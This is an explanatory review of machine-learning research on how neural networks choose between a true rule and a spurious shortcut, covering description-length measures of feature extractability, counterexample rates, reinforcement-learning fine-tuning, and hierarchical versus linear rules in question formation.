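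Blier and Ollivier calculate that encoding the labels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits takes 199 kilobits without a model and 4.10 kilobits, or 2 percent as much, with their best network. Voita and Titov show why code length can be more informative than accuracy. They trained classifiers on word vectors from ELMo, an early pre-trained language model, to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag drawn at random for each word. In ELMo's lowest layer, the classifier was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent, against 93.7 for parts of speech). But encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits, against 173 for parts of speech, because a classifier can memorize random tags only after it has seen many of them.

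### What 397.64 kilobits means

For the number task, Lovering and colleagues compute the code length of 200,000 labels in kilobits and average it over three runs. To measure the spurious feature, they train the network to separate "spurious only" from "neither" sequences. They measure the target feature in two ways, once with a 2 in every sequence ("both" against "spurious only") and once with no 2 in any sequence ("target only" against "neither").

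| True rule | Detecting the 2 | Detecting the target, 2 always present | Detecting the target, 2 never present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| First two numbers are equal | 0.42 | 175.74 | 193.92 |
| Two neighbours are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 248.68 |
| First number equals the last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 607.46 |
| *Sent without a model* | *200* | *200* | *200* |

They define *relative extractability* as the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature. A value above 1 means the target is easier to detect. Their published ratios match the middle column of target values, at about 1.26 for "contains a 1" and between 0.001 and 0.002 for the other rules.

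The value for "contains a 1" is close to the minimum. The first block holds 0.1 percent of the data, so its 200 labels take 200 bits to encode for any feature. The other 199,800 labels together take about 90 more bits.

The hardest features had longer codes than the 200 kilobits needed without a model. The code for "first equals last" took nearly two bits per label. Even if the network had predicted the last 100,000 labels perfectly, it would have needed an average of nearly four bits for each of the first 100,000, so it must often have assigned high probability to the wrong label. Lovering and colleagues confirm that the networks overfitted the small early blocks. These features were barely learnable from the amounts of data in most blocks, though that doesn't mean the network could never learn them.

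Above 200 kilobits, the measure also starts to show how confident the network's mistakes were rather than how much regularity it found, since on balance it found none that helped. This makes the ranking of the hard features doubtful. Jha and colleagues measured the same four features with a very similar LSTM and got about 80 kilobits for equal first numbers, 120 for "first equals last" and 250 for equal neighbours, so the last two features swapped places. The safest reading of the number experiment is that it compares one rule as easy as the shortcut with three rules that are hundreds of times harder, and tests no rule of intermediate difficulty.

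### Could not learn, or did not prefer

A network that keeps using the 2 may have been able to learn the true rule but learned the easier one instead, or it may have been unable to learn the true rule at all. To distinguish these cases, one can train the same network on the target feature alone, with no cue that predicts the label. If it fails there too, its failure with the cue present is not evidence of a preference for the easier rule.

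Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this control in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on English sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical feature and a superficial one. For example, the main verb ended in "-ing" exactly when "the" came before "a". They also fine-tuned every model on each feature alone and excluded models that failed this control from the comparison. They dropped one feature, whether a sentence contains two words with opposite meanings, because only the model with the most pre-training could learn it alone. Models with little pre-training could learn the remaining grammatical features alone, so inability to learn them does not explain why these models mostly followed the superficial features when both were available. Only the model with about 30 billion words of pre-training followed the grammatical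 feature with some regularity.

For the number task, Jha and colleagues ran the control when they measured description length. They trained the LSTM on 200,000 examples, half with the target feature and half without, and its final validation error was below 7.5 percent for every feature. The validation sequences used numbers that did not occur in training (presumably apart from the 1 and the 2), so the network could not have reached this error by memorizing pairs. The LSTM can therefore learn all four rules reasonably well, but one should expect some error on the hard ones even without a shortcut.

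But this control uses far more evidence than the network gets at a low counterexample rate. At 1 percent, the mixed training set has 2,000 "spurious only" sequences, and these are the only ones that a network relying on the 2 gets wrong. A fair control, which neither study reports, would train a new network to separate those 2,000 sequences from the 99,000 "both" sequences. The description lengths suggest that this network would fail, because networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of the hard features did worse than chance. At low rates, then, too little evidence is probably the better explanation for the failures on the three hard rules. At 50 percent, with 100,000 "spurious only" and 50,000 "both" sequences, that explanation is much weaker.

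### When the target also appears alone

Jha and colleagues, whose study came first, varied both kinds of counterexample, adding between 0 and 100,000 each of "spurious only" and "target only" sequences to the starting 200,000. They trained 1,191 networks, covering every pairing of ten amounts of each kind for four rules, with about three runs per combination.

Each kind of counterexample improved accuracy mainly on its own cell. In a regression with standardized variables, the number of "spurious only" examples had a coefficient of 0.37 for accuracy on that cell and an insignificant 0.03 for accuracy on "target only". The number of "target only" examples had a coefficient of 0.46 for accuracy on its own cell and −0.14 for accuracy on "spurious only".

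The negative coefficient comes partly from the results with few "target only" examples. Up to about 2,000 of them, or 1 percent of the starting set, accuracy rose on "target only" and "both" but stayed flat or fell on "spurious only" and "neither". Jha and colleagues explain this as a move from one rule about the 2 to another, in which the network answers 1 more often when there is no 2. Beyond that point, accuracy rose in all four cells together. A rule based on the 2 alone could not produce this rise, because it would treat "both" and "spurious only" sequences alike. These have opposite labels, so any gain on one would be a loss on the other.

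Their results also support the conjunction as an account of the hard rules. When they added "spurious only" examples for "first equals last" and for equal neighbours, networks could reach perfect accuracy on the other three cells but never high accuracy on "target only". Such a network can tell "both" from "spurious only" sequences, so it has learned to detect the target, but it answers 1 only when there is also a 2. This is more direct evidence against "could not learn" than the control, because these networks had the shortcut available.

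The conjunction can't fully explain the results for equal neighbours. When "spurious only" sequences were as common as "both" sequences, the average information between the 2 and the network's answers was close to zero, and the target feature had much less influence than it should have. A network that followed the conjunction exactly would still show 0.31 bits on a test set with four equal cells. Some of these networks had apparently stopped using the shortcut without switching to the rule. Jha and colleagues suspect that networks in this range learn other regularities, such as particular pairs of numbers, that do not carry over to new sequences.

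For equal neighbours, they also show that the two kinds of counterexample interact. With 0 or 10 "target only" sequences in training, no number of "spurious only" sequences changed the error on "target only". With "target only" sequences at about 1 percent, adding "spurious only" ones could raise the error. People often add examples that break a shortcut and then test on more examples of the same kind, which would show the gain on those examples but miss unchanged or higher error on the other kind.

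All of these networks started from 200,000 examples. Jha and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the effect of 2,000 counterexamples (1 percent of the data) depends on their number or their proportion. The same uncertainty applies to the 0.1 percent that was enough for "contains a 1".

### Grammatical sentences and pre-trained models

Lovering and colleagues next look for the same relation in English. A model has to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the sentences are generated from templates, so the rule is still known. In one dataset, the target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious feature and makes the sentence ungrammatical. Other spurious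 features include sentence length, verb tense and whether certain words appear. Of the 20 datasets, seven concern agreement, four concern words like "ever" that need a negation or something similar before them, and nine concern sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what he recognized".

They fine-tune four pre-trained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) and an LSTM that starts from GloVe vectors, which are fixed word representations based on how often words occur together. Each dataset has 2,000 training examples and the same seven counterexample rates as before. The minimum sufficient counterexample rate for each dataset and model is the lowest rate at which the model's F-score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, is above 0.99. They correlate this rate with relative extractability across the 20 datasets using Spearman's ρ, which compares rankings and is −1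 if the order is exactly reversed. As a check, they repeat the analysis with another measure of extractability, the area under the validation loss curve during training.

| Model | ρ with description length | ρ with area under the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| LSTM with GloVe vectors | −0.58 | 0.02 |

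The easier the target feature was to detect relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the transformers needed. When the target was the easier of the two, they solved the task even with no counterexamples. This supports the hypothesis over a range of difficulties that the number task did not cover, and for the transformers the relationship holds under both measures.

In the control, which trained models on each target feature in isolation, BERT and T5 scored above 0.99 on all 20 features, so their failures at low rates of counterevidence were not failures to represent the rule. The LSTM solved only 11 of the 20. On the other nine datasets, no rate of counterevidence would be sufficient, and a high error is not evidence that the LSTM prefers the shortcut. The LSTM's correlation disappears with the second measure.

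The correlations rest on a coarse measure, since the minimum sufficient rate can only take one of the seven values tested, and the smallest nonzero value, 0.1 percent, amounts to two sentences. The test sets also lack the "target only" cell. A model that requires both the target and the spurious feature would therefore pass every test, so a score above 0.99 shows that the model no longer follows the spurious feature alone, but not that it has learned the true rule. For RoBERTa, the difficulty of the spurious feature by itself correlates with the needed rate at −0.73, almost as strongly as the ratio does, while the difficulty of the target correlates at only 0.14. The ease of the shortcut may therefore explain most of the result in that model.

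Lovering and colleagues write that they have not established a causal link between how easily a model detects the target feature and how many counterexamples it needs. Features that are easy to detect may differ from hard ones in other ways that affect training. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes the target feature easier to detect, then seeing whether it needs fewer counterexamples.

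### The same hypothesis under reinforcement learning

Developers often follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and receives a score instead of a correct label. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) test whether the relation also holds there. They give GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and train it to continue them. The model gets a high reward for positive text if the prompt contains the target feature, and for negative text if it doesn't. A separate sentiment classifier computes the reward, which they scale to between 0 and 1.

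They plant the features at the start of the prompts. In one task, the target feature is the word "film" instead of "movie", and the spurious feature is the word "A". "A film review:" has both features, "Film review:" has only the target, and "A movie review:" has only the spurious feature. Training uses "both", "neither" and "spurious only" prompts, and testing also includes "target only" prompts. The next table covers four of the six tasks. The other two use the symbols $ and # as features and have ratios of 1.33 and 1.58.

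| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Rate needed for high reward on "spurious only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0% |

The hypothesis predicts this order. The top and bottom rows are particularly useful to compare because they swap the roles of the same two features. The model needed the highest rate of counterexamples tested when the hyphen was the spurious feature, and none when it was the target.

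The 50 percent in the top row probably doesn't mean the model learned to count spaces. Cruz and colleagues designed that target to be nearly impossible to detect, and at high rates the reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply. They suggest that the model learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. At a rate of 50 percent, only a quarter of the training prompts have the target feature, so this policy is right three times out of four. It also earns a high reward on every "spurious only" prompt. This row is therefore a case of "could not learn", so the evidence for a preference comes from the other tasks.

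Results on "target only" prompts were mixed. In the rating task, the reward on these prompts rose with the counterexample rate. In most of the other tasks with hard targets it didn't, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases. With the hyphen as the target, the reward was high even without counterexamples. Cruz and colleagues excluded all runs in which the model did badly on "neither" prompts, because they judged that training had not converged. This is reasonable for studying what successful training produces, but it means that the results don't show how often training fails. A larger GPT-2 and a second set of tasks based on toxic text gave similar results.

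In an appendix, they return to the four rules of the number task with a small transformer and sequences of ten digits. The transformer has to produce five more digits, in increasing order if the target feature is present and in decreasing order otherwise. Detecting a 2 took about 215 bits and detecting that the first digit equals the last took 741, so the hardest target was only about three and a half times as hard to detect as the cue. When the target was "contains a 1", the transformer reached a reward above 0.9 at a counterexample rate of 10 percent. When it was "first equals last", the transformer did not reach a high reward on the "spurious only" and "target only" cells at that rate and needed substantially more evidence. The LSTM of Lovering and colleagues had needed a rate of only 0.1 percent for "contains a 1", but the network, the vocabulary and the form of the answer all differ,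 so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

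## Training sets that fit two rules equally well

When the training set contains no counterexamples, the true rule and the shortcut fit the labels equally well, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Lovering and colleagues treated this case as the lowest of a range of counterexample rates. Other researchers have designed entire experiments around it because it lets them compare the biases of different networks. The most studied example comes from English grammar.

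### Two rules for forming a question

Moving the auxiliary verb "can" to the front turns "My walrus can giggle" into a question. Two rules fit this example. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so it depends on grammatical structure. The linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first.

| Sentence | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| The newt can confuse my yak who will sleep. | Can the newt confuse my yak who will sleep? | Can the newt confuse my yak who will sleep? |
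| The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak. | Can the newt who will sleep confuse my yak? | Will the newt who sleep can confuse my yak? |

Both sentences contain "can" and "will". In the first, the clause "who will sleep" describes the yak, so "can", the main verb's auxiliary, is also the first auxiliary in the sentence. In the second, the clause describes the newt, so "will" comes before "can".

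The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions of the second kind, yet all children learn the hierarchical rule. He concluded that an innate constraint makes people look for rules about structure. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested whether neural networks without such a constraint could learn the same rule. They generated 120,000 training sentences from a small grammar with 66 words. Each sentence ended with a symbol indicating whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. The training set had no questions made from sentences with a relative clause on the subject, so both rules fitted every question in it. It did include sentences of this type as examples to copy, because without them the data would be consistent with a language in which subjects never have relative clauses.

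The withheld questions are a cue-conflict test because their first auxiliary is never the main one. The networks rarely got a whole question right (13 percent of the time for the best architecture), often because they dropped or confused words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word of the output to see which auxiliary the network had moved.

### Results for recurrent networks

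All the networks had an encoder, which reads the sentence word by word, and a decoder, which writes the answer. McCoy and colleagues compared LSTMs with two other recurrent designs. A simple recurrent network (SRN) has no gates, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) has gates but keeps one state vector instead of the LSTM's two. They trained each design with and without attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's intermediate states.

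Only the GRU with attention moved the main auxiliary much more often than the first one. The GRU without attention moved the first auxiliary almost every time, as did most LSTMs, with or without attention. The SRNs moved neither auxiliary clearly more often than the other.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, repeated the experiment with two kinds of attention. Location-based attention selects input positions without regard to their contents, while content-based attention takes the contents into account. Each cell in the table gives the median, across 100 networks, of the share of withheld questions that began with the main auxiliary.

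| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed the in-distribution test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Content-based attention raised the SRN's score, but the GRU scored much lower with it than with location-based attention. The 2018 experiment used location-based attention, judging by its description, so the earlier finding about "GRUs with attention" holds for only one kind of attention.

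A plausible reason for some of the gap between GRUs and LSTMs is that a GRU keeps the values in its state between −1 and 1, while the values in an LSTM's memory can grow without limit. This makes it easier for an LSTM to count words, which is useful for a rule about position. When McCoy and colleagues limited the memory values of the LSTM with location-based attention, its score rose from 5 to 43 percent. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 percent.

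In the 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoder's final state and could recover the main auxiliary from every GRU and LSTM design. As with BERT and shared words, the information was available to the networks that moved the first auxiliary, but they did not base their answers on it.

#### The effect of subject-verb agreement

The 2018 experiment used two versions of English, one with the auxiliaries "can", "could", "will" and "would", which go with any subject, and one with "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't", which have to agree with the subject. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", the second auxiliary, "do", agrees with "walruses" even though "newt" is closer. Agreement therefore gives indirect evidence that grammatical structure matters, but it doesn't show which auxiliary to move.

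All six architectures moved the main auxiliary significantly more often in the version with agreement. The test used only sentences in which both auxiliaries agreed with the subject, so a network could not find the answer from agreement alone. Evidence elsewhere in the training data can therefore affect which of two rules a network learns, even when every example of the task fits both.

#### What the first word leaves out

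A network that starts its question with the main auxiliary has not necessarily learned the hierarchical rule. Forming a question also requires deleting that auxiliary from its old position. McCoy and colleagues examined this for the GRU with attention, the design that seemed most hierarchical. They could analyse 65 percent of its outputs in terms of which auxiliary it had moved and which it had deleted. The table gives the two most common patterns, followed by the outputs that applied one of the two rules in full:

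| Output for "The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak" | Rule it follows | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the newt who sleep can confuse my yak? | neither | 24% |
| Can the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak? | hierarchical, without the deletion | 21% |
| Will the newt who sleep can confuse my yak? | linear | 7% |
| Can the newt who will sleep confuse my yak? | hierarchical | 3% |

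Children often make the error in the second row, but the error in the first row never appeared in a study of children learning English. The first-word score counts both errors as hierarchical. If only complete questions counted, the linear rule would be ahead, 7 percent to 3 percent. It is therefore fair to say that these networks preferred the main auxiliary, but too strong to say that they learned the hierarchical rule.

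### Networks built as trees

In the 2020 study, McCoy and colleagues also tested networks whose design should favour the hierarchical rule. The ON-LSTM, which updates its memory in a nested order meant to imitate a sentence's structure, moved the main auxiliary only 5 percent of the time. Another network received the correct grammatical tree of each sentence. Its encoder combined words into phrases and phrases into a sentence along the tree's branches, and its decoder reversed the process. This network moved the main auxiliary 99 percent of the time. It got 69 percent of the withheld questions completely right, while every other network got almost none completely right.

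A second task tested whether any of these preferences were general. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). In the training data, both nouns took the same verb form. The tree network chose the hierarchical form 94 percent of the time. No ordinary recurrent network that passed the in-distribution test scored above 4 percent, not even the GRU that had scored 78 percent on questions. The GRU's success on questions must have come from something particular to that task.

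McCoy and colleagues tested whether a tree network can learn only hierarchical rules by adding examples that fit just one rule, the hierarchical rule in some training sets and the linear rule in others. On questions, the tree network and an ordinary GRU both reached 100 percent first-word accuracy with either rule. Like training on the target feature alone, this control checks what a network is able to learn. Both networks could learn both rules, so their different answers on the ambiguous data reflect different biases.

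Two further controls tested whether the preference came from the tree-based design or from the information in the trees. When the network received trees of a uniform shape, regardless of the grammar, its score on questions fell to 5 percent. When an ordinary GRU received the correct trees as brackets in the text, it scored 35 percent on questions and 0 percent on tense. The preference therefore required both correct trees and a network whose computation followed them. But the correct trees already identify the subject and the position of the main auxiliary, which is much of what the hierarchical rule requires. The experiment does not show whether a network that had to work out the trees would have the same preference.

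More recent work has tried to build in less structure. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) adds a stack, a form of memory suited to nested structure, to transformers without giving them parse trees. The paper reports a much stronger preference for hierarchical rules than in standard transformers, especially on question formation, but the results vary across tasks.

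### Transformers and the role of the copying examples

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) summarises the conflicting conclusions of early work with transformers. Petty and Frank (2021) found that transformers follow the linear rule. Murty and colleagues (2023) replied that the training had been too short, because transformers can switch to the hierarchical rule long after they master the in-distribution test. Ahuja and colleagues (2024) found that transformers make this switch only when they are trained to predict text word by word.

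Qin and colleagues looked for the cause in the copying examples. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch on three training sets that contained the same questions but differed in their copying examples. The first set had no copying examples. In the second, every copying example had a relative clause at the end of the sentence, as in "my yak who will sleep" in the first table. In the third, every copying example had a relative clause on the subject, which linguists call centre-embedded because the clause interrupts the main sentence.

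All the transformers scored 100 percent on the in-distribution test. With either of the first two sets, none of the 50 random seeds led to the hierarchical rule. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so these were 50 separate training runs on the same data. The transformers strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when trained with centre-embedded copying examples.

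Qin and colleagues suggest that centre-embedded sentences make subjects and verbs hard to track by position, because a clause of varying length can come between them. Representing the structure of such sentences helps a network predict them, and the network then seems to use this structure for questions too.

According to the frequencies McCoy and colleagues report, about a quarter of their 2018 training examples were copies of sentences with a relative clause on the subject. They had added these as a precaution, but such examples can determine which rule a transformer learns. Although the questions fitted both rules equally well, the training set as a whole favoured one of them. The recurrent networks all had the same training set, so comparisons between them are still valid, but the result for any single architecture reflects both its inductive bias and these copying examples.

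### Four tasks with one to a few dozen examples

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, avoid most of this hidden evidence by making the training sets extremely small. They start by asking what f(4) is if f(3) = 6. The answer is 6 if f is constant, 7 if it adds 3, and 8 if it doubles its input. The one example fits all three rules, so the learner's answer reveals its bias.

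Their tasks use strings of symbols. Writing aˡ for the symbol a repeated l times, the four tasks are:

- **Count or memorize.** The only training example maps aˡ to bˡ. Given a string of a different length m, a learner that counts outputs bᵐ, and a learner that memorizes outputs bˡ again.
- **Add or multiply.** The only example maps aˡ to b²ˡ. With l = 10, the training output has 20 symbols. For an input of length 12, memorizing gives 20 symbols, adding gives 22 and multiplying gives 24.
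- **Hierarchical or linear.** Four examples have one symbol in the middle and four copies of a symbol on each side, as in aaaabaaaa, which maps to b. The hierarchical rule outputs the middle symbol, and the linear rule outputs the fifth. On the shorter string aabaa, they give b and a.
- **Compose or memorize.** Each of 40 input symbols has its own output symbol. A modifier, "thrice", makes the output repeat three times, and the training set shows it with 6, 24 or 36 of the symbols. For the others, a learner can apply "thrice" in the same way or ignore it.

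They tested LSTMs with and without attention, transformers, and convolutional networks, which process a sequence through small windows of neighbouring symbols. In the main experiments, they trained each network with 100 seeds.

#### Two measures of preference

The *fraction of perfect agreement* (FPA) between a learner and a rule is the share of seeds for which the trained network's output matches the rule on every held-out input. If 97 of 100 networks count correctly on every held-out length, the FPA for counting is 0.97. A network that differs from the rule on even one held-out input doesn't count towards the FPA, so the FPA can be zero for every rule even when the networks' outputs match one rule much more often than the others.

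The second measure applies the description length from the previous section to a whole rule. Alice first sends the training outputs, then the outputs that a candidate rule C gives for the held-out inputs. The length of the rule, L(C), is the number of nats needed to send the second part (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If L(C₁) is smaller than L(C₂), Kharitonov and Chaabouni say that the learner is biased towards C₁.

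If a network already follows a rule after the original training, the rule's code length is almost zero. But a rule can also have a short code because the network learns it from one or two further examples. The measure therefore combines what a network does by default with how easily it learns a rule, whereas the FPA reflects only the default.

#### Counting from a single example

The results for count or memorize differ sharply between architectures:

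| Learner | Length of the training example | Seeds that count | Seeds that memorize | L for counting | L for memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 40 | 100% | 0% | 0.01 | 97.51 |
| | 30 | 97% | 0% | 0.01 | 72.67 |
| | 20 | 7% | 0% | 2.49 | 55.67 |
| | 10 | 0% | 0% | 88.27 | 48.67 |
| LSTM with attention | 40 | 99% | 0% | 7.84 | 121.48 |
| | 30 | 96% | 2% | 1.14 | 83.48 |
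| | 20 | 70% | 16% | 5.73 | 49.33 |
| | 10 | 0% | 20% | 98.12 | 8.46 |
| Convolutional network | 10 to 40 | 0% | over 90% | over 592 | under 1.4 |
| Transformer | 10 to 40 | 0% | over 97% | over 113 | under 11.2 |

Every LSTM without attention learned to count from one example of length 40, but none did from an example of length 10. A second measure, code length, is useful at length 20, where only 7 percent of the seeds counted perfectly. The counting rule had a far shorter code than the memorizing rule, so most of these networks were probably close to counting.

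Some of the effect of training length may come from how the test lengths were chosen. They always ran from ten below the training length to ten above it, which is 30 to 50 for a training example of length 40 but 0 to 20 for one of length 10. The test at length 10 therefore requires a much larger relative extrapolation. Scaling the test range with the training length would show how much of the difference remains.

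In the add-or-multiply task, the LSTMs' behaviour also depended on the length of the training input. LSTMs without attention added in 95 percent of seeds at length 10 and multiplied in 94 percent at length 20. LSTMs with attention memorized the output in 97 percent of seeds at length 5 and multiplied in 98 percent at length 20. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that LSTMs avoid adding very large numbers. Convolutional networks and transformers memorized the output at every length.

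In the hierarchical-or-linear task, all the convolutional networks followed the linear rule, while 69 percent of the transformers, 30 percent of the LSTMs with attention and 5 percent of the LSTMs without attention agreed perfectly with the hierarchical rule. Description lengths were also shorter for the hierarchical rule in both kinds of LSTM, which seems to contradict the linear preference that McCoy and colleagues found.

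Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the conflict to dropout, a technique that sets a random share of a network's values to zero during training. They used a rate of 0.5, and McCoy and colleagues used 0.1. They write that LSTMs shift to linear behaviour at low rates, but in their appendix, LSTMs trained without dropout showed no significant preference for either rule. Low dropout could explain why a hierarchical preference disappears, but not why McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs followed the linear rule so consistently. The two papers' tasks also have little in common apart from the names of the rules.

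In the compose-or-memorize task, 75 percent of the convolutional networks trained on "thrice" with 36 symbols applied it correctly to all the remaining symbols. With 24 symbols, 13 percent did, and with 6, none did. The transformers mostly ignored "thrice".

### A third rule and a fixed test set

Wilson and Frank (2023) overturned the conclusion about transformers in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they reran the hierarchical-or-linear and compose-or-memorize tasks with the same kinds of networks. They point out that a third rule also fits the four training strings in the hierarchical-or-linear task, which is to count the symbols and output the less frequent one.

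| Input | Hierarchical (middle symbol) | Linear (fifth symbol) | Counting (less frequent symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaaabaaaa (training) | b | b | b |
| aabaa (original test) | b | a | b |
| abaaa (added by Wilson and Frank) | a | a | b |

In the original test, the odd symbol was always in the middle, so the hierarchical and counting rules always gave the same answer. Wilson and Frank moved the odd symbol to other positions. On the new test, 79 percent of the transformers agreed perfectly with the counting rule and none with the hierarchical rule. The convolutional networks still favored the linear rule, with an FPA of 0.84. No LSTM followed any of the three rules perfectly, but on inputs where the hierarchical and linear rules give different answers, the LSTMs still matched the hierarchical rule more often than the linear one, as Kharitonov and Chaabouni had found.

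Wilson and Frank then tried to make the transformers prefer the hierarchical rule. They trained on 40 strings of different lengths, which ruled out the linear rule, and the middle symbol was still the less frequent one. All 100 transformers counted. When short strings were more common than long ones, as they would be in a recursive grammar, 95 percent still counted. Wilson and Frank also added brackets that marked the nesting, so that babab became [b[a[b]a]b]. Fewer transformers then counted perfectly, but none became consistently hierarchical. Many convolutional networks did output the middle symbol for the bracketed strings, but this is weak evidence that they learned a hierarchical rule. The middle symbol is the only one with an opening bracket directly before it and a closing bracket directly after it, and a convolutional network can detect that pattern in a window of three symbols.

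In question formation, a third rule also fits every training question. It moves the first auxiliary that doesn't come directly after "who" or "that". On "The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak", this rule correctly moves "can". It fails only on relative clauses such as "that the newt will confuse", where other words separate "that" from the auxiliary. Such clauses are one of the three relative-clause forms in the 2018 grammar, so a network following this rule would score roughly two thirds on the first-word measure without using any tree structure.

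Wilson and Frank object that the test set in the compose-or-memorize task changed size. With 40 symbols in total, a network that has seen "thrice" with 36 of them needs to get only 4 right for perfect agreement, but one that has seen it with 6 needs to get 34 right. If a network had a 93 percent chance of getting each new symbol right, independently of the others, it would agree perfectly 75 percent of the time on 4 symbols, 31 percent on 16 and 8 percent on 34. The scores for convolutional networks fell from 75 to 13 to 0 percent across these test sizes, so test size could account for a good part of the drop, though probably not all of it.

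Wilson and Frank used 100 symbols, tested every network on the same set of about 50, and sorted the answers into 22 patterns instead of two. Perfect agreement almost disappeared, with only 3 of 300 convolutional networks following any one pattern throughout. The lower consistency could come from the larger test, which makes perfect agreement harder to reach, or from training sets that covered less of the vocabulary. A training set with 36 modified symbols had previously covered 90 percent of the vocabulary but now covered only 36 percent.

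As the number of modified training symbols grew, the convolutional networks' most common answer became the correct symbol repeated three times, as in the original study. Transformers still mostly failed to compose, but they often produced three copies of a wrong symbol instead of ignoring "thrice". LSTMs often gave the correct symbol followed by two copies of another one. Wilson and Frank count this as composition in a wider sense, since both parts of the input affect the output. They did not rerun the count-or-memorize and add-or-multiply tasks, so those results stand as first reported.

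They also found a case where networks learned composition easily. SCAN is a set of written commands for a simulated robot, such as "jump twice". When "jump" occurred only on its own in training, networks of every kind did badly on longer commands containing it. When "jump" also occurred in longer training commands, but never where "twice" or "thrice" applied to it, all the networks handled most of the new commands. They made more mistakes when "jump" stood directly before "twice" or "thrice", a pairing that never appeared in training. As with the copying examples, related training data strongly affected how the networks extended the rule.

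### In what sense one of the rules is true

In question formation, the training set alone doesn't show which rule is true. McCoy and colleagues labelled the withheld questions by the hierarchical rule because English speakers use it. If they had labelled them by the linear rule, the training set would have been the same, but the GRU without attention would have scored about 99 percent instead of 1 percent. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that the linear rule was a poor inference from the training data.

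The four tasks of Kharitonov and Chaabouni have no true rule beyond the training examples, so there is no correct output for a¹². Kharitonov and Chaabouni list candidate rules and use agreement scores to record which one a network follows. They note that memorizing the single training example is enough to explain the training set fully. An answer could be called an error or a shortcut only if the task had a stated purpose.

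Kharitonov and Chaabouni measure a rule's simplicity by its length under a particular network. They connect this measure to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which favours continuations that short programs can produce. Which rule is shorter depends on the network. For an LSTM trained on a string of length 40, counting is shorter than memorizing, while for a transformer counting is far longer. Treating the shortest rule by this measure as the true one would therefore not provide an independent standard for judging the network.

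A claim about inductive bias also depends on which rules the researchers thought of. Transformers with the same settings seemed to follow a hierarchical rule on one test set and a counting rule on another. What looked like counting could in turn be a fourth rule. The experiments give firmer evidence of how a network responds to the tested inputs and which of the rules considered are inconsistent with its answers.

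### What differences between seeds do to claims about an architecture

Two networks with the same design and the same training data can follow different rules. In the 2018 study, most LSTMs with attention moved the first auxiliary, but one seed produced a network that moved the main auxiliary almost every time. In the 2020 study, scores for SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 17 to 90 percent, with the median of 64 shown in the table above. These differences would not have shown up in the networks' in-distribution scores.

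Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this spread with 80 seeds per setting. They trained transformers on question formation and varied the share of copying examples that favour the hierarchical rule. When this share reached 10 percent, the mean score jumped from near 0 to 80 percent. But the individual networks split into two groups. Some stayed at 0, always following the linear rule, while the others scored between 80 and 100 percent. Even when all the copying examples favoured the hierarchical rule, some networks learned the linear rule.

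Network size affected how scores were distributed. With three layers, most transformers scored around 70 percent, so each of them applied the rules inconsistently. With six layers, most scored 100 percent and some scored 0. An average of 70 percent could therefore describe a group of networks that are all inconsistent, or a group in which seven out of ten strictly follow one rule and the rest follow the other. The median can also mislead, because a small change in the group can move it from one extreme to the other. If 51 of 100 networks score 100 percent and the rest score 0, the median is 100 percent, but it would be 0 if two of those 51 scored 0 instead.

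The rule a model follows can also change during a single run. Qin and colleagues tested their transformers every 2,000 training steps. Accuracy on the in-distribution test stayed stable, but in some runs accuracy on the withheld questions swung up and down until the end. When the training data contained many different sentence structures, the runs that settled finished at 0 or 100 percent accuracy on the withheld questions. For a run that hadn't settled, the reported rule depends partly on when the researchers stopped training.

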